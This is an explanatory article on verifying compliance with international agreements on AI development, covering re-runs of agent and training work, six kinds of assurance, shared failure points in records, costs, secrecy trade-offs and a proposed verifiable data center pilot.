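Each option for the verifier's chips has a drawback. Using the same model of chip as the operator would reproduce the results closely, but the manufacturer might have built in a hidden flaw. The operator could instead convert its code to run on the verifier's chips, but the results would then match less exactly. The verifier could also imitate the operator's chip in software, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computing time, which would turn the 19 accelerator-hours into 190,000.

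### Why an agent's work is harder to repeat

A training run is usually a fixed program processing a fixed set of data, but an agent chooses each step based on what has just happened. If the model picks a different word at 08:12, the agent may propose a different rule and write a different program. By the afternoon, two honest attempts at the same task could have little in common.

The agent's choices also depend on its surroundings, such as a file that another agent edited or a message from a colleague. OpenAI's engineers could not fully reconstruct these conditions even for their own replays.

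Repeating individual steps is more practical. With sampled recomputation, the verifier could re-run, say, 20 of the 2,000 requests in the gateway's log. Baker and colleagues think random variation between such runs can be controlled with little overhead.

However, repeating a request does not check whether its prompt is accurate. If the prompt at 15:39 contains errors of 2.31 and 2.38, the model will reply "Keep rule B" whether or not anyone trained anything, so the verifier also has to trace those numbers to job 88213 and repeat part of that job. Some inputs were not computed and cannot be checked this way. For example, running the model again cannot establish that a researcher wrote a message included in the prompt.

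Training is usually easy to repeat, but reinforcement learning is a partial exception. The model generates its training data as it learns, so the operator cannot shuffle all the data beforehand. This removes one of the better defenses against false transcripts, although Baker and colleagues think checks on how the model generated the data might compensate.

### Six independent kinds of assurance

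Baker and colleagues combine several of these methods in a scheme with six "verification layers". These are six largely independent kinds of assurance, and they do not correspond to the levels of a data center. Each is supposed to be able to answer four questions by itself:

- Did the operator really do the work it declared?
- Does that work comply with the rules?
- Did the declared data centers do any other large-scale work?
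- Does the operator have hidden data centers?

Records from a job scheduler or an inference gateway could not be enough to answer all of these questions. In this scheme, they would mostly serve as the operator's declarations, which the six kinds of assurance would test. The table gives the paper's 2025 assessment of each.

| Kind of assurance | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Some features are common, but current and next-generation chips are unlikely to be secure enough |
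| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Can be added to existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved and the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Sensors estimate total use, and trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work | Can be added to existing chips, but has unsolved technical problems and probably needs trusted clusters |
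| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to introduce, with uncertain effectiveness |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and well precedented, with uncertain effectiveness |
| National intelligence | States gather evidence through informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Well precedented and possible without cooperation, with uncertain effectiveness |

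Methods that rely on people can test a stated purpose in a way that machines cannot. An inspector could show a researcher the description "Check that servers 1–8 compute correctly" and ask privately whether it was true. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies to send relevant staff to the verifier's office regularly, so that a visit would not identify anyone as a whistleblower.

Automated research leaves fewer people to ask. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, but the example experiment needs only one person to give the agent its task. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that automation could weaken these methods, so an agreement on automated research could rely least on the kinds of assurance that are closest to ready.

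### Records that fail together

Two records are much better than one if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose an operator has a one in ten chance of falsifying each record unnoticed. If the attempts are independent, the chance of falsifying both unnoticed is one in a hundred. But if one administrator can change both records with the same password, the chance may still be one in ten.

The records in the example have several weaknesses in common:

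| Evidence compared | What they may share | How both could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trace, gateway log and scheduler entry | The developer's administrators | One manager orders matching edits |
| Device readings and copies of the weights | The chip vendor's signing key | One firmware version undercounts the work and skips the copies |
| Original training run and re-run | The chip design | The same hidden flaw alters both results |
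| Device readings and external power sensor | The operator's technicians | Technicians tamper with the chip and move the sensor |

If an agreement used one vendor's chips for signed readings, attestation and confidential re-runs, anyone who obtained that vendor's key might be able to falsify all three.

Taking signing authority away from the vendor, or using devices from several suppliers, would reduce dependence on the vendor. Baker and colleagues point out that people also add some protection, because a state that tampers with chips needs engineers and technicians who might disclose the tampering.

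### The price of more evidence

Extra records cost money even when everyone is honest. As a rough guide to the cost of replacing insecure chips, Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Retrofitting external devices would avoid that expense, but the verifier would still need trusted clusters for the re-runs.

More comparisons also produce more innocent mismatches, for example when two clocks disagree or a job restarts after a fault. Suppose a facility ran 625 experiments a day and the verifier made three comparisons for each. If each comparison had an independent 1% chance of producing such a mismatch, about 19 experiments a day would need an explanation.

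The loss of secrecy may be harder to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors sent to check might also have spied. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks treats the two numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspections.

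The article argues that agreements on AI would face a worse version of this problem because improving one part of verification can weaken another. Each added check may reveal something valuable, but restricting what the verifier learns leaves more doubt about compliance. Better AI analysis helps the verifier detect violations, but also infer secrets from the same data. Even a series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports to analyse later with better tools.

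Shared identifiers would add to this risk because they make scattered records easy to combine. Suppose a company ran 120 small experiments on one project and then reserved 10,000 accelerators. An analyst who knew only the identifiers and times could guess that one of the experiments had worked.

According to the article, monitoring should have "filterability", meaning the inspected side can separate evidence of compliance from its secrets and confirm what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. Whether this is possible against a state is still conjecture. The identifiers could be matched inside the trusted cluster, with only the mismatches released. But if the same cluster also did the re-runs, one flaw could hide both a missing entry and a false result.

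### A proposal for a fully verifiable data center

No experiment has yet tested the whole combination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposed a way to do so in August 2026. A new AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would coordinate efforts to build a fully verifiable data center. The consortium's members would agree on a complete design and try to show that it could run frontier AI work at a reasonable cost. US intelligence agencies and other skilled attackers would look for ways around the checks.

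IFP expects a complete prototype to require a series of pilot projects. It describes the technologies as immature and the field as tiny, with barely 50 people working on it worldwide by some optimistic measures. It recommends shared test hardware and a competition before the data center. Each team in the competition would get a small cluster, such as one of less than one megawatt. The teams would make mock agreements with each other and could win prizes for breaking them undetected or proving that another team had cheated.

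A trial in the data center could measure how often the checks fail. Testers acting as attackers could hide jobs of known sizes, including one in the spare hours of a permitted job and one described as a hardware check. The number of tests would matter, because a verifier that found all of 30 hidden jobs could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

The trial could also measure false alarms and how much the logging slows honest work. To test whether a single breach could compromise many records, the organizers could give the attackers one administrator's password or one vendor's key and count how many records they falsify. To test secrecy, a separate team could receive only the verifier's files and try to work out what the researchers had discovered.

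The pilot would test the checks on jobs like train.py only if it ran such jobs. It might only serve finished models, since IFP also calls the project a verifiable AI inference data center. The pilot also could not measure how likely a verifier is to find an undeclared site elsewhere, a task that IFP assigns to intelligence agencies.
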